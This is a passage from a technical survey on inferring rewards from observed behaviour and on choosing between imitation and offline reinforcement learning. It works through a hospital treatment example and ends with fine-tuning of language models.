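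Cao and colleagues prove that observing how an agent pursues the same aims under two different discount factors, or in two sufficiently different environments, determines the reward up to an added constant. In the patient example, the second hospital's treatment rate for severe patients is enough. Any compatible reward gives treatment of a severe patient an immediate advantage of 1.39 − 0.27(c(mild) − c(severe)), where c is the potential used to shape that reward from the log-policy reward. If the second hospital treats 21% of its severe patients, the advantage must be −1.31, so c(mild) − c(severe) = 10. Only the overall level of c remains unknown, and changing it adds the same amount to every reward.

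The second environment must differ from the first in a way that helps distinguish between possible rewards. According to *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022), this fails if one potential in the first environment and another in the second produce the same shaped reward, because both environments are then consistent with both the original and the shaped reward. The agents must also share a reward. Otherwise, a difference between two hospitals may reflect what the doctors want instead of what the drug does.

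### Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning

The last approach restricts what the reward can depend on. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, which Justin Fu, Katie Luo and Sergey Levine introduced in 2017, uses a reward g(s) that depends only on the state. Like GAIL, it trains a classifier to tell the expert's transitions from the learner's, so it needs to run policies in the environment. Its classifier has a special form:

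D(s, a, s′) = exp f / (exp f + π(a | s)), where f = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s).

Here π is the learner's current policy, g is meant to capture the reward, and h is meant to absorb any shaping. The learner's reward is ln D − ln(1 − D) = f − ln π, so maximizing it favors high f while keeping the learner's choices random. Training ideally ends when the learner matches the expert and the classifier can do no better than D = 1/2. At that point f = ln π, where π is now the expert's policy, which cloning would also have provided.

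Kang sets out when g is also the right reward. Suppose that each action leads to one certain next state and that the true reward r depends only on the state. Then ln π = r(s) + γV(s′) − V(s). Setting this equal to f and writing Δ = h − V gives

g(s) − r(s) − Δ(s) + γΔ(s′) = 0.

If two actions in state s lead to states x and y, the equation holds for both, so Δ(x) = Δ(y). Two states are linked if the agent can reach both in one step from the same state. If these links connect all the states, Δ is the same everywhere, and g equals the true reward plus a constant. If the states fall into separate groups, each group can have its own constant, so the reward is again ambiguous.

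The proof also requires adversarial training to converge exactly, which it may not do in practice. If the dynamics are random, the learned score depends on which next state occurs but ln π doesn't, so the two may be unable to match exactly. Replacing h(s′) with its expected value fixes this mismatch. Recovering the reward then requires that only constant functions have the same expected next value under every action.

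The state-only assumption can conflict with the log, whereas a normalisation cannot. In the patient example, the assumption means that treatment matters only through its effect on next month's state. The doctors' choices in severe cases would then imply that a mild patient is worth 5.1 more than a severe one (1.39/0.27), but their choices in mild cases would imply a difference of 15.4 (1.39/0.09), so no state-only reward can explain both.

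### Recovering a normalised reward with GenPQR

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* turns the algebra into a method called GenPQR, short for Generalized Policy-to-Q-to-Reward. Every compatible reward has the form ln π + c(s) − γE[c(s′) | s, a]. Requiring its μ-weighted average to equal g gives

c(s) = Σₐ μ(a | s) {g(s) − ln π(a | s) + γE[c(s′) | s, a]}.

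This is the ordinary Bellman equation for the value of following policy μ when the reward is g − ln π. It is linear and has one solution, and methods for evaluating policies from logs can already solve it. GenPQR solves an equivalent equation with the signs reversed:

1. Train a classifier to predict the action from the state, and let û(s, a) be the logarithm of its predicted probability.
2. Solve Q(s, a) = û(s, a) − g(s) + γE[Σ_b μ(b | s′) Q(s′, b) | s, a]. One way is to start with Q = 0, compute the right-hand side for every logged transition, fit a regression to the results, and repeat with the new Q.
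3. Report the reward r̂(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Σ_b μ(b | s) Q(s, b) + g(s).

In the monthly patient example, if not treating is the reference action, step 2 gives Q = −9.04 for an untreated mild case and −11.56 for an untreated severe one. For a treated severe case, Q is −0.22 − 0.9(0.5 × 9.04 + 0.5 × 11.56) = −9.49. Step 3 then gives a reward of −9.49 + 11.56 = 2.07, which matches the table.

Small errors in the classifier can become large errors in the reward. When γ is 0.9, the error bound multiplies errors in û by ten even with ideal coverage, because each reward depends on a discounted sum of log-probabilities. Nearly deterministic policies are especially hard, since estimating the logarithm of a tiny probability takes a lot of data.

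The experiments compare GenPQR with DeepPQR, an earlier method that learns values from the transitions in which the agent took the reference action. GenPQR uses transitions from all actions. Both methods started from the same estimated policy in a simulated environment with deterministic transitions. The results in the table are averages over 100 runs.

| Trajectories | Share of reference actions | DeepPQR, mean squared reward error | GenPQR, mean squared reward error |
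|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 16% | 2.60 | 0.91 |
| 1,000 | 16% | 1.48 | 0.76 |
| 2,500 | 25% | 0.70 | 0.60 |

The advantage is large when reference actions are scarce and shrinks as they become plentiful. With 40 possible actions, DeepPQR's error rose above 4, while GenPQR's stayed below 0.5.

In another experiment, which had 20 actions, the researchers estimated g from a separate sample of states and outcomes. With 5,000 outcome trajectories, this version of GenPQR had an error of 0.21, compared with 0.44 for GenPQR with a reference action. With only 100 trajectories, using the outcomes gave no clear benefit.

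In all these simulations, the reference action's true reward was zero. The results therefore show that GenPQR estimates a normalised reward well, but they don't test what happens when the analyst chooses the wrong normalisation.

### Comparing policies in the same environment

The ambiguity does not affect comparisons between policies under the same dynamics and discount factor. Shaping adds c(s₀) to the value of every policy that starts in state s₀, so the difference in value between two policies is the same under every compatible reward. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* concludes that an analyst making such a comparison can use the logarithm of the cloned policy and skip the rest of GenPQR.

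In the first hospital, then, an inferred reward adds no information to a copied policy and known dynamics. It may still help when the log is short, if the reward has a simpler form than the policy. It can also be easier to read, but the sign of the 1.39 in "treating a severe patient is worth 1.39" depends on the normalisation.

### Predicting behaviour in a new environment

The analyst needs the right compatible reward when the dynamics or the discount factor change. Under new dynamics, a potential c that had no effect before changes the apparent reward of each action by

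γ(E_new[c(s′) | s, a] − E_old[c(s′) | s, a]).

In the second hospital, this is 0.9 × (0.2 − 0.5) × 10 = −2.7 for treating a severe patient, which turns an advantage of 1.39 into a disadvantage of 1.31.

Villin and colleagues tested transfer in randomly generated environments with 20 states and five actions. The learners saw 100 expert trajectories from one or more of ten training environments. The researchers then measured the learners' largest loss relative to the expert across 1,000 new environments. In the "evenly diverse" sets, the training environments differed to a similar degree. The "unevenly diverse" sets mixed similar environments with isolated ones.

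| Method | Training environments | Loss × 100, evenly diverse | Loss × 100, unevenly diverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | One | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| Inferred reward | One | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Robust imitation (RIME) | Several | 4.91 | 24.47 |
| Inferred reward | All ten in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Inferred reward | Chosen for information | 2.86 | 12.63 |

A reward inferred from one environment transferred worse than a cloned policy in both settings. This is understandable because cloning amounts to using the log-policy reward, and there is no particular reason to expect an arbitrary choice among the other compatible rewards to do better.

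In the evenly diverse sets, most of the improvement came from seeing several environments. RIME, which learns a single policy and no reward, cut the loss from 15.05 to 4.91. Inferring a reward from all ten environments reduced it to 3.15. In the unevenly diverse sets, cycling through the environments barely improved on cloning. The clear gain came from asking the expert for demonstrations in the environments where they were expected to improve the current estimate most. In a separate navigation task, this strategy sometimes chose unsolvable mazes, because an expert who wanders at random when no goal is reachable shows that the accessible squares are equally rewarding.

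Villin and colleagues also prove a bound on the loss in a new environment. One part of the bound shrinks as demonstrations accumulate, but more demonstrations don't reduce the other part, which depends on aspects of the reward that matter in the new environment but have no effect on behaviour in any of the training ones. These experiments tested transfer under favourable conditions, with small environments and an expert who fitted the assumed model exactly. An analyst with a finished log from one hospital also can't request demonstrations elsewhere.

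*Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the analyst has already chosen a normalisation and studies how estimation error carries over from one environment to another. The obvious procedure estimates the reward in the first environment and then plans with it in the second, so any error in the estimated reward affects the plan. The paper's coupled method solves the equations for both environments together, which cancels part of this error to a first approximation.

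They tested it on a sepsis simulator with 128 states and eight actions, changing the dynamics, the discount factor and the randomness of choice. With 2,500 expert episodes, the coupled method cut the mean squared error in the new environment's state values from 83.4 to 6.7, but regret fell only from 0.171 to 0.168. A variant of the method also had a regret of 0.168, although its reward error was more than three times that of the two-step procedure (18.6 against 5.6). Even after the analyst has fixed the normalisation, then, a more accurate reward does not guarantee a better policy.

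If nobody can justify a normalisation, the analyst has to choose among rewards that make different predictions. In *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) average over these rewards. They point out that treating every reward between −1 and 1 as equally likely, though seemingly neutral, makes some expert policies more likely than others before any data are seen. They instead use a distribution that treats policies evenly, and derive a formula for the average compatible reward. Averaging is a reasonable way to act without knowing the expert's reward, but it adds no evidence about what the expert wanted.

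### Measuring how far apart two rewards are

Evaluating reward inference requires a measure of error that ignores harmless differences. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) introduced one called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison). EPIC first removes shaping from each reward by subtracting the average reward available in the current state and adding the discounted average available in the next state. It then computes the correlation ρ between the two standardised rewards over a chosen distribution of transitions and reports √((1 − ρ)/2). The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards, 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposites.

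*STARC* (2023) describes a family of distances between rewards that are also unaffected by how a reward varies with the next state, as long as its average for each state and action stays the same. Two rewards are equivalent under these distances if they rank all policies in the same order under the given dynamics.

STARC and EPIC give different results for the patient example. The log-policy and shaped rewards rank every policy identically in the first hospital, so their STARC distance is zero. Their EPIC distance, with all states, actions and next states equally likely, is 0.73, about the same as for unrelated rewards. EPIC removes shaping of the form c(s) − γc(s′), which uses the next state that actually occurs and has no effect on behaviour under any dynamics. The shaped reward instead contains an average over the first hospital's dynamics. STARC is therefore the better guide to behaviour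 in the first hospital, but the large EPIC distance is a useful warning about the second.

*Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that the standard form of EPIC requires rewards for transitions that may never occur, where a learned reward can be badly wrong because it had no training data. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) addresses the related problem of comparing rewards when the data contain few of the possible transitions.

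### Aims and irrationality

Everything so far assumes that the agent chooses better actions more often. People also make systematic mistakes, and we cannot detect them from how well the maximum-entropy model fits. The model can perfectly fit any policy that gives every action a nonzero probability, so a perfect fit is no evidence that the agent was pursuing a reward at all.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) examines what can be inferred about a person's reward without an assumption about their rationality. It describes a person by a reward and a planner, the rule that turns a reward into a policy. As Jarrett and colleagues also note, every reward then fits every policy, because the planner might produce the observed behaviour whatever the reward. Watching the person in more environments need not help, because the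 unknown planner can account for the behaviour there too.

The usual response to too many explanations is to prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this fails, measuring simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. A program that already contains the policy needs only a few more lines to produce any of these pairs:

- a planner that always follows the observed policy, with a reward of zero
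- a planner that maximises immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the person does
- a planner that minimises immediate reward, with a reward of −1 for whatever the person does

Any compatible pair must also contain enough information to produce the policy, so these empty explanations are close to the shortest possible. The second explanation resembles the log-policy reward, which also rewards the agent for doing what it would have done anyway.

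Preferring the simplest explanation also doesn't distinguish a reward from its opposite, because reversing both the planner and the reward leaves the policy unchanged and adds almost nothing to the program's length. In the one-step patient log, treatment rewards of −1.39 for mild cases and +1.39 for severe ones fit if the doctors are fairly competent and tend to pick the action with the higher reward. The opposite rewards fit equally well if the doctors tend to pick the action with the lower reward, which would mean that they want to do harm and usually fail.

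Armstrong and Mindermann prove the results about empty and reversed explanations, assuming a programming language that can express the basic operations briefly. They only conjecture that the explanation people would consider reasonable is much longer than the shortest one. In support, they cite the detail needed to describe human biases and disagreements about what counts as rational. Even if the conjecture were false, simplicity would still not distinguish a reward from its opposite.

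A weaker assumption about rationality can still lead to false conclusions about the reward. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) derives exact conditions on how far an agent may depart from each standard model before this happens. In the patient example, with a zero-reward reference action, misjudging how random the doctors' choices are only rescales the rewards, which does not change their signs or the ranking of policies. Misjudging how much the doctors care about the future is more serious because it can reverse a sign. If their true reward is the shaped one and the analyst assumes that they ignore next month, the analyst will infer a reward of 1.39 for treating a severe patient, when the true reward is −1.31.

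*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) extends this kind of analysis to agents who don't discount the future at a constant rate. The analyst can also be wrong about which options the agent had. A doctor who didn't prescribe a drug may have judged it useless, or the pharmacy may have run out.

People routinely judge what others want and where they go wrong, and their judgements often agree. Observation alone cannot support these judgements, so people must share assumptions about which aims are likely and what counts as roughly rational. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions and hope that a few of them, combined with enough data, will be enough to infer aims. Most people would dismiss the idea that the doctors want to do harm and usually fail, but their reason would come from what they know about doctors,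 not from the log.

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes two main ways researchers have tried to supply such assumptions. Some build known biases, such as overvaluing the near future, into the model and estimate their strength along with the reward. This works only for biases that someone has thought to include. Others learn the planner from data, for example by observing what mistakes people make on tasks where the aim is known, then applying that model to tasks where it is unknown. This assumes that people make similar mistakes in both kinds of task, which their choices in the second kind cannot confirm on their own.

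## When recorded outcomes improve on imitation

Cloning a policy and inferring a reward don't require recorded outcomes. If the log includes them, using them seems like an obvious improvement. In the patient log, a perfect copy of the doctors' policy has value 0.56, while choosing treatments by their recovery rates gives 0.60.

But outcomes are noisy. A log of only 100 patients in the same proportions would contain 10 treated mild patients and 40 untreated ones, and in more than a quarter of such logs the treatment would appear to help mild cases. The doctors' habits would be much easier to see, since almost none of these logs would show them treating most mild patients. If the doctors are usually right, copying their more common choice is safer with a log this small than comparing recovery rates.

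### How far a log is from an optimal agent's

Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, measure the quality of a log with a coefficient C*. Let ρ(x) be the share of future cases with context x, let μ(x, a) be the share of log entries with context x and action a, and let π*(x) be the optimal action in context x. Then C* is the smallest number that satisfies

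ρ(x) / μ(x, π*(x)) ≤ C* for every context x.

A log produced by an optimal agent on the same mix of cases has C* = 1. The coefficient grows as optimal actions become rarer, and is infinite if the agent never took the optimal action in some context. In the patient log, half of the patients are mild cases, and untreated mild cases make up 40% of the entries, so the ratio for mild cases is 0.5/0.4 = 1.25. The ratio for severe cases is the same, so C* = 1.25. If the doctors had decided each patient's treatment by tossing a coin, C* would be 2.

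With S contexts (at least two) and N records, a pessimistic method, which picks the action with the best lower confidence bound, has expected regret of order at most

√(S(C* − 1)/N) + S/N,

ignoring constants and logarithms. For the patient log, the first term is 0.022 and the second 0.002, for a total of about 0.024. A purely expert log of the same size would leave only the 0.002. Rashidinejad and colleagues also prove that no method can improve on this rate in the worst case.

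The S/N term comes from contexts where the log happens to contain no example of the optimal action, which is a problem for cloning too. The first term comes from noise in the outcomes. This noise matters only in contexts where inferior actions make up a substantial share of the log, and C* limits how common those contexts can be. In the other contexts, the optimal action makes up most of the log, and a pessimistic method picks it because the alternatives are rare and therefore heavily penalized.

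An analyst cannot calculate C* without knowing the optimal policy, but the algorithm doesn't require C* as an input. The same algorithm achieves the fast 1/N rate of imitation on a nearly expert log and the slower 1/√N rate on a mixed one.

But the constants are large. The version of the algorithm in the theorem subtracts √(2000 ln(2SKN)/n) from each action's average outcome, where K is the number of actions and n is how often the action appears in that context. In the patient log, this penalty is 6.7 for the doctors' more common action and 13.4 for the rarer one, while outcomes lie between 0 and 1. The algorithm would therefore pick the more common action whatever the recovery rates were. The figures of 0.024 and 0.002 show how the error scales. For outcomes to affect the choice in a log this small, the analyst has to use much smaller penalties.

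For chains of decisions, C* compares how often the optimal policy visits each state and action with how often they appear in the log. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove a regret bound of order S/((1 − γ)⁴N) when C* is almost exactly 1, and √(SC*/((1 − γ)⁵N)) otherwise. They conjecture that pessimism is also optimal for nearly expert logs, where their upper and lower bounds don't match.

### Counting actions instead of comparing outcomes

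The rate above applies when there are at least two contexts. With only one, an analyst who knows that the agent usually acts optimally can do far better by ignoring the outcomes and picking the agent's most frequent action.

Suppose a log contains only severe patients, and the doctors treat each one with probability 0.8. Treatment is the most common action in the log unless at least half of the patients happen to go untreated. The probability of this falls exponentially with the number of records, and for 50 patients it is at most 1 in 70,000. The corresponding bound for the pessimistic method is of order √(C*/N), which is 0.16 here.

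A pessimistic method does worse because it allows for the possibility that the rarer action is better. If two actions differ in value by about 1/√N, N records are too few to tell reliably which is better, so a method that relies on outcomes will often choose wrongly. Raising the penalty on rare actions makes the method rely more on counts, and with a large enough penalty it picks the most frequent action. But the same penalty would work very badly on a log where only one record in six shows the optimal action. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that no single setting of their penalty achieves the best rate for both kinds of log.

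With two or more contexts, counting can fail permanently. For any C* between 1 and 2, there are problems in which picking the most frequent action in each context loses at least C* − 1, however large the log grows. For example, suppose 80% of a hospital's future patients will be mild, but its log comes from a specialist clinic:

| Severity | Treated | Untreated | Share of log | Share of future patients |
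|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 0 | 640 | 64% | 80% |
| Severe | 160 | 200 | 36% | 20% |

Here C* is 0.80/0.64 = 0.20/0.16 = 1.25, the same as in the original patient log. But the clinic left most of its severe patients untreated, so the most frequent action is wrong for them. At the recovery rates of the patient log, this mistake would lower the hospital's overall recovery rate by 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.06. A method that uses the recorded outcomes would easily correct it, because the difference in recovery rates between treated and untreated severe patients is about six standard errors.

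This example works only because the clinic's mix of patients differs from the hospital's. If the two mixes were the same, a C* below 2 would mean the agent took the optimal action more than half the time in every context. The original patient log meets that condition, so counting gives the optimal policy there. But an analyst who saw only the doctors' actions couldn't know whether the condition held.

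Using outcomes carelessly can be worse than ignoring them. Rashidinejad and colleagues show that picking the action with the highest average outcome can have an expected loss of almost 0.3, even when more than 90% of the log shows the optimal action. This can happen because an inferior action that appears once and happens to succeed has a perfect average, so it can be chosen over the optimal one.

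### Cloning against offline reinforcement learning

Offline reinforcement learning is off-policy learning for chains of decisions, using only a finished log. Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?*, compare its guarantees with those of cloning when the total reward of an episode is at most 1, as in a task that ends in success or failure. With S states, N records and an effective horizon H = 1/(1 − γ), the regret bounds relative to the optimal policy are of the following order:

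- Cloning: (C* − 1)H/2 + SH/N
- Pessimistic offline reinforcement learning: √(C*SH/N) + C*SH/N

More data doesn't reduce the first term of cloning's bound, because even a perfect copy of the agent repeats its mistakes. Suppose there are 50 states, a horizon of 100 and a million records. If C* is 1.001, the bounds are 0.055 for cloning and 0.076 for reinforcement learning. If C* is 1.002, cloning's bound rises to 0.105, while reinforcement learning's barely changes. Over a long horizon, even a few mistakes per thousand steps can favour reinforcement learning. These are only upper bounds, so either method could do better on a particular log.

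When C* is 1, Kumar and colleagues prove that no method can improve on cloning in the worst case. They identify two situations in which reinforcement learning may still do better on expert data. In the first, the policy will start from different states than the expert did, which raises C* above 1 even if the expert never erred. In the second, only a few states are critical. For example, a robot can approach an object in many ways but must grip it precisely. Reinforcement learning can use rewards to learn that most approaches are equally good, whereas cloning trains the policy to reproduce the expert's exact movements everywhere. Their proof for critical states assumes that every action appears some minimum number of times in every state, which is unusual for an expert's log.

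They also argue that mistakes in a log can be useful. A log of flawless driving has no examples of a car returning from the shoulder. If the log includes some poor steering and its consequences, reinforcement learning can learn what to avoid and how to recover. Under an additional coverage condition, the bound grows with √H instead of H, so a noisy log can be better than an expert log of the same size.

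The experiments used conservative Q-learning (CQL), which learns the value of each action and is designed to underestimate the value of those the log doesn't support. The table gives scores in per cent, averaged over three runs. The first three columns of results use expert data, and the last uses an equal amount of data from a noisy version of the expert, including failed attempts.

| Task | Cloning | CQL, untuned | CQL, tuned | CQL, noisy data |
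|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium maze | 53.2 | 20.8 | 55.9 | – |
| Medium maze, varied starting points | 55.2 | 19.0 | 67.0 | – |
| Large maze | 4.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | – |
| Open a drawer and grasp an object | 33.2 | 22.8 | 51.9 | 92.4 |
| Close one drawer, open another, grasp | 17.4 | 20.0 | 49.7 | 90.3 |
| Move an obstacle, open a drawer, grasp | 14.5 | 12.3 | 23.5 | 85.7 |
| Use a hammer (human expert) | 71.0 | 62.5 | 78.1 | – |
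| Open a door (human expert) | 86.3 | 70.3 | 79.1 | – |

CQL's advantage over cloning on expert data depends heavily on tuning. Untuned CQL did worse than cloning on nine of the eleven tasks in the full comparison. After tuning, it did better on eight, although several of these gains were within the noise. The tuning used only the log, and Kumar and colleagues reported cloning's best checkpoint, which favored cloning. The results with noisy data are much more convincing. On the three grasping tasks, CQL trained on noisy data scored 59 to 73 points higher than a clone trained on expert data.

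Later benchmark work gives a similar picture, with less enthusiasm for reinforcement learning on good data. Asadulaev, Karray and Takac (2025), in *Expert or Not?*, test TD3+BC, which chooses a policy π to maximise the average of

λQ(s, π(s)) − (π(s) − a)²

over the states s and actions a in the log. The first term favours actions with high estimated value, and the second penalises departures from the logged action. They tried twelve settings of the balance between the two on simulated walking and running tasks. As the weight on value increased, scores improved on low-quality logs, but stayed the same or fell on high-quality ones.

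An analyst rarely knows how good a log is, so Asadulaev and colleagues propose a score that measures how far the logged actions are from random ones, taking their estimated values into account. In their tests, the score correlated strongly with the performance of several offline algorithms. However, a log can be far from random because the agent was consistently wrong, so the score still depends on good value estimates.

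In Islam's classroom trial, unlike in Kumar and colleagues' experiments, apprenticeship learning did better than offline reinforcement learning, and it used much less data. Human decisions can reflect information that a model of the outcomes misses, and data quality can matter more than quantity.

### Cloning weighted by outcomes

The choice between copying and optimising need not be all or nothing. One compromise is to weight cloning by outcomes, as Aouali and Sakhi do for very large action sets. Ma, Wang and Narayanaswamy (2019), in *Imitation-Regularized Offline Learning*, derive an objective of this kind from propensity weighting. With the weights wᵢ and propensities pᵢ defined as before, the estimated improvement over the observed policy is the average of (wᵢ − 1)Yᵢ. Since w − 1 is never less than ln w, and assuming that outcomes are never negative,

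(1/n) Σ (wᵢ − 1)Yᵢ ≥ (1/n) Σ Yᵢ ln π(Aᵢ | Xᵢ) − (1/n) Σ Yᵢ ln pᵢ.

The last sum doesn't depend on the new policy, so an analyst can maximise the lower bound without knowing any propensities by maximising the middle sum, which is the usual log loss weighted by outcomes.

In the patient log, with recovery coded as 1, this means cloning only the decisions for patients who recovered. Of the 340 mild patients who recovered, 60 had received treatment, so the new policy treats 18% of mild cases. Of the 220 severe patients who recovered, 200 had received treatment, so it treats 91% of severe cases. The new policy's value is 0.578, which is 0.018 higher than that of the doctors' policy, and the lower bound guarantees an improvement of at least 0.010. With enough data and a flexible policy class, this method never does worse than the observed policy, because it raises the probability of actions with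 above-average outcomes and lowers the probability of the rest. The version that also divides each outcome by its propensity gave a value of only 0.53 in the earlier example, because it removes the doctors' preferences, which were mostly right in this log.

Ma and colleagues add a second term that rewards imitation regardless of outcome. The combined objective is

maximise (1/n) Σ (Yᵢ + ε) ln π(Aᵢ | Xᵢ),

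so its effect is to add a constant ε to every outcome. A larger ε makes the policy more like the doctors'. At ε = 1, it treats 19% of mild cases and 83% of severe ones, for a value of 0.565.

Penalising the imitation loss gives up some expected improvement in return for a more reliable estimate. The variance of propensity weighting depends on how far the weights are from 1. When the weights w are close to 1, the imitation loss, measured as the average of −ln w, is about half their variance. The penalty therefore limits the variance without estimating it directly from a few extreme records.

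A record with a very large weight can have a large effect on an estimate. Ma and colleagues analysed a public log of 21 million advertising decisions from Criteo, in which the largest weight for one policy was 49,000. In the half of the data that contained this record, the policy's estimated click rate was 52.6 ± 18.7 per 10,000 advertisements. In the other half, it was 44.7 ± 2.1.

The best results on this log came from always taking a learned policy's most probable action. Used this way, the regularised policy gained between 0.6 and 2.9 clicks per 10,000 advertisements over a plain imitation policy. The imitation policy, which ignored clicks, gained between 0.2 and 2.4 when used the same way. These intervals mostly overlap, so most of the benefit may have come from removing randomness rather than from using outcomes. We would expect this if the old system usually chose well but sometimes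 explored.

### Penalties for leaving the observed policy

Another compromise is to maximise the estimated value minus a penalty for moving away from the observed policy. If the penalty is KL(π‖π₀), the KL divergence between the new policy and the observed policy π₀, and its weight is 1/η, the best policy is

π(a | x) ∝ π₀(a | x) exp(η r̂(x, a)),

where r̂ is the estimated outcome. At η = 0, this is cloning. As η grows, it approaches the policy that always picks the best estimated action. In the patient log, η = 5 gives treatment rates of 13% for mild cases and 95% for severe ones, with a value of 0.585.

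Staying close to the observed policy also keeps evaluation feasible over a long horizon. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, explain that propensity weights multiply over the steps of an episode. Propensity weighting over many steps is practical only for policies that barely differ from the observed one, because even moderate factors compound quickly. If each step can contribute a factor of 1.25, the product can reach 87 after 20 steps and almost five billion after 100. If the largest factor per step is only 1 + 1/H, the product stays below 2.72 at any horizon H.

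Methods based on value functions avoid this multiplication by combining data from paths that pass through the same states. They can then evaluate a path that no logged episode followed from start to finish, as long as the log covers the states and actions along it. But they must estimate the values of individual actions, and a policy that maximises those estimates will favour actions whose values are overestimated. Penalties for departing from the observed policy keep the learned policy close to actions for which the log has data.

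The methods that need the least computation improve the policy only once. They estimate what each action is worth if the observed policy chooses every later action, then shift probability towards the better actions. This misses improvements that require several changes together. Suppose a first drug leads to 90% recovery if doctors follow it with a second drug and 30% if they don't, while giving neither leads to 50%. If doctors follow the first drug with the second only a tenth of the time, the first drug appears to lead to 36% recovery, and a method that improves the policy once will avoid it. Full reinforcement learning first finds that the second drug should follow the first, then updates the value of the first drug to 90%.

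Researchers call this stitching, because the best policy combines parts of different episodes. Cloning only the most successful episodes also fails to find that policy when no single episode contains all the right choices. In Kumar and colleagues' experiments on seven Atari games, one round of improvement did significantly worse than CQL on noisy data, even though the researchers had tuned the one-round method by running it in the games.

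### Imitation as a source of propensities

An analyst who wants to optimise may still need to imitate first, because a cloned policy can supply the propensities that many logs don't record. Using these estimates can give a more precise result than using the true propensities. With 1,000 patients, the estimated value of treating only severe cases has a standard error of 0.017 if the analyst uses the treatment rates in the log, compared with 0.020 for the true probabilities. If doctors treat 82% of severe patients instead of the expected 80%, dividing by 0.82 corrects for the excess, while dividing by 0.80 gives the treated patients too much weight.

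The clone must estimate probabilities well, so log loss is the right way to fit it. A classifier that only predicts the most likely action would assign a propensity of zero to the 100 treated mild patients. The clone must also use severity as an input, since otherwise every propensity would be 0.5.

Ma and colleagues point out that outcome-weighted cloning can find a policy without propensities, but we can't tell from it whether that policy is better than the old one. They suggest using the cloned policy to check this. A doubly robust estimator gives some protection if the clone is inaccurate.

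### Fine-tuning language models

Developers of language models face the same choice between imitation and optimisation. In supervised fine-tuning, they train a model to reproduce example answers token by token, which is behaviour cloning applied to text. If they first generate many answers and keep only the correct ones, they are still cloning, but they use outcomes to select which answers to clone.

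Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, argue that this kind of fine-tuning already optimises a lower bound on expected reward. Let π₀ be the policy that generated the answers, let R be 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and suppose π₀ could have generated any answer that the new policy π might give. The derivation has three steps.

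1. Rewrite the expected reward with propensity weights: V(π) = E₀[R π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)], where E₀ averages over prompts x and answers y written by π₀.
2. For any positive number u, u ≥ 1 + ln u. Setting u = π/π₀ gives V(π) ≥ E₀[R(1 + ln π(y | x) − ln π₀(y | x))].
3. Let c be the share of correct answers and E₊ the average over those answers. The bound becomes V(π) ≥ c E₊[ln π(y | x)] + c(1 − E₊[ln π₀(y | x)]).

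Only the first term depends on π, and maximising it is the same as fine-tuning on the correct answers. Outcome-weighted cloning is based on the same inequality.

*Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhu, Su and colleagues, 2025) states the bound without the second term. That version is true but guarantees nothing useful, because log-probabilities are never positive and the bound is therefore zero or less. With the second term, the bound equals the true reward when π = π₀ and becomes looser as π moves away from π₀. Suppose the original model answers a question correctly 10% of the time. A policy that perfectly imitates its correct answers would always be right, but the bound guarantees an expected reward of only 0.1 × (1 + ln 10) ≈ 0.33.

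Cloning successes can achieve more on mathematics questions than in the patient log, where it raised recovery only from 0.56 to 0.578, because a correct answer is correct every time the model gives it, whereas a patient may recover by luck after the wrong treatment. The difficulty is generalising to new questions. The data also omit questions that the original model never answered correctly, and easy questions contribute the most examples.

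*Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) describes a further trade-off in training on wrong answers. Training that also lowers their probability can become unstable, because the logarithm of a probability has no lower limit. Removing the wrong answers prevents this but tends to keep the model close to the policy that generated the data, so developers have to generate new answers to make further progress. Filtering whole conversations also discards good replies in conversations that ended badly, which rules out stitching. *Q-SFT* modifies the fine-tuning loss for multi-turn conversations so that token probabilities correspond to the long-term values of actions.

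If people wrote the examples and there are no failures to compare them with, the link to reinforcement learning is weaker. The implied reward is 1 for reproducing the example exactly and 0 for anything else, including a correct answer in different words. The bound still holds, but few developers care about the quantity it bounds.

### Importance-weighted and probability-weighted fine-tuning

Qin and Springenberg tighten the bound by introducing another distribution q, such as a recent copy of the model. Applying the same inequality to π/q gives

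V(π) ≥ E₀[R (q/π₀)(1 + ln π − ln q)],

which is exact when π = q. In practice, this means fine-tuning on correct answers with weights q/π₀, which increase for answers that the current model favours more than the original one did. In the patient log, applying the method once more after cloning the recoveries raises the policy's value from 0.578 to 0.586, and repeating it moves the policy towards the optimum. The weights can become extreme, so the method clips them. Qin and Springenberg report a score of 66.7% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition. In a comparison by *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025), which limits how far each update can move the model, importance weighting behaved similarly during training but ended with lower scores than the paper's own method.

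Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, weight each token by the probability the model currently gives it. They start by rewriting the direction in which fine-tuning changes the model, for an example answer y*, as

∇ ln π(y* | x) = E_π[(1[y = y*]/π(y | x)) ∇ ln π(y | x)],

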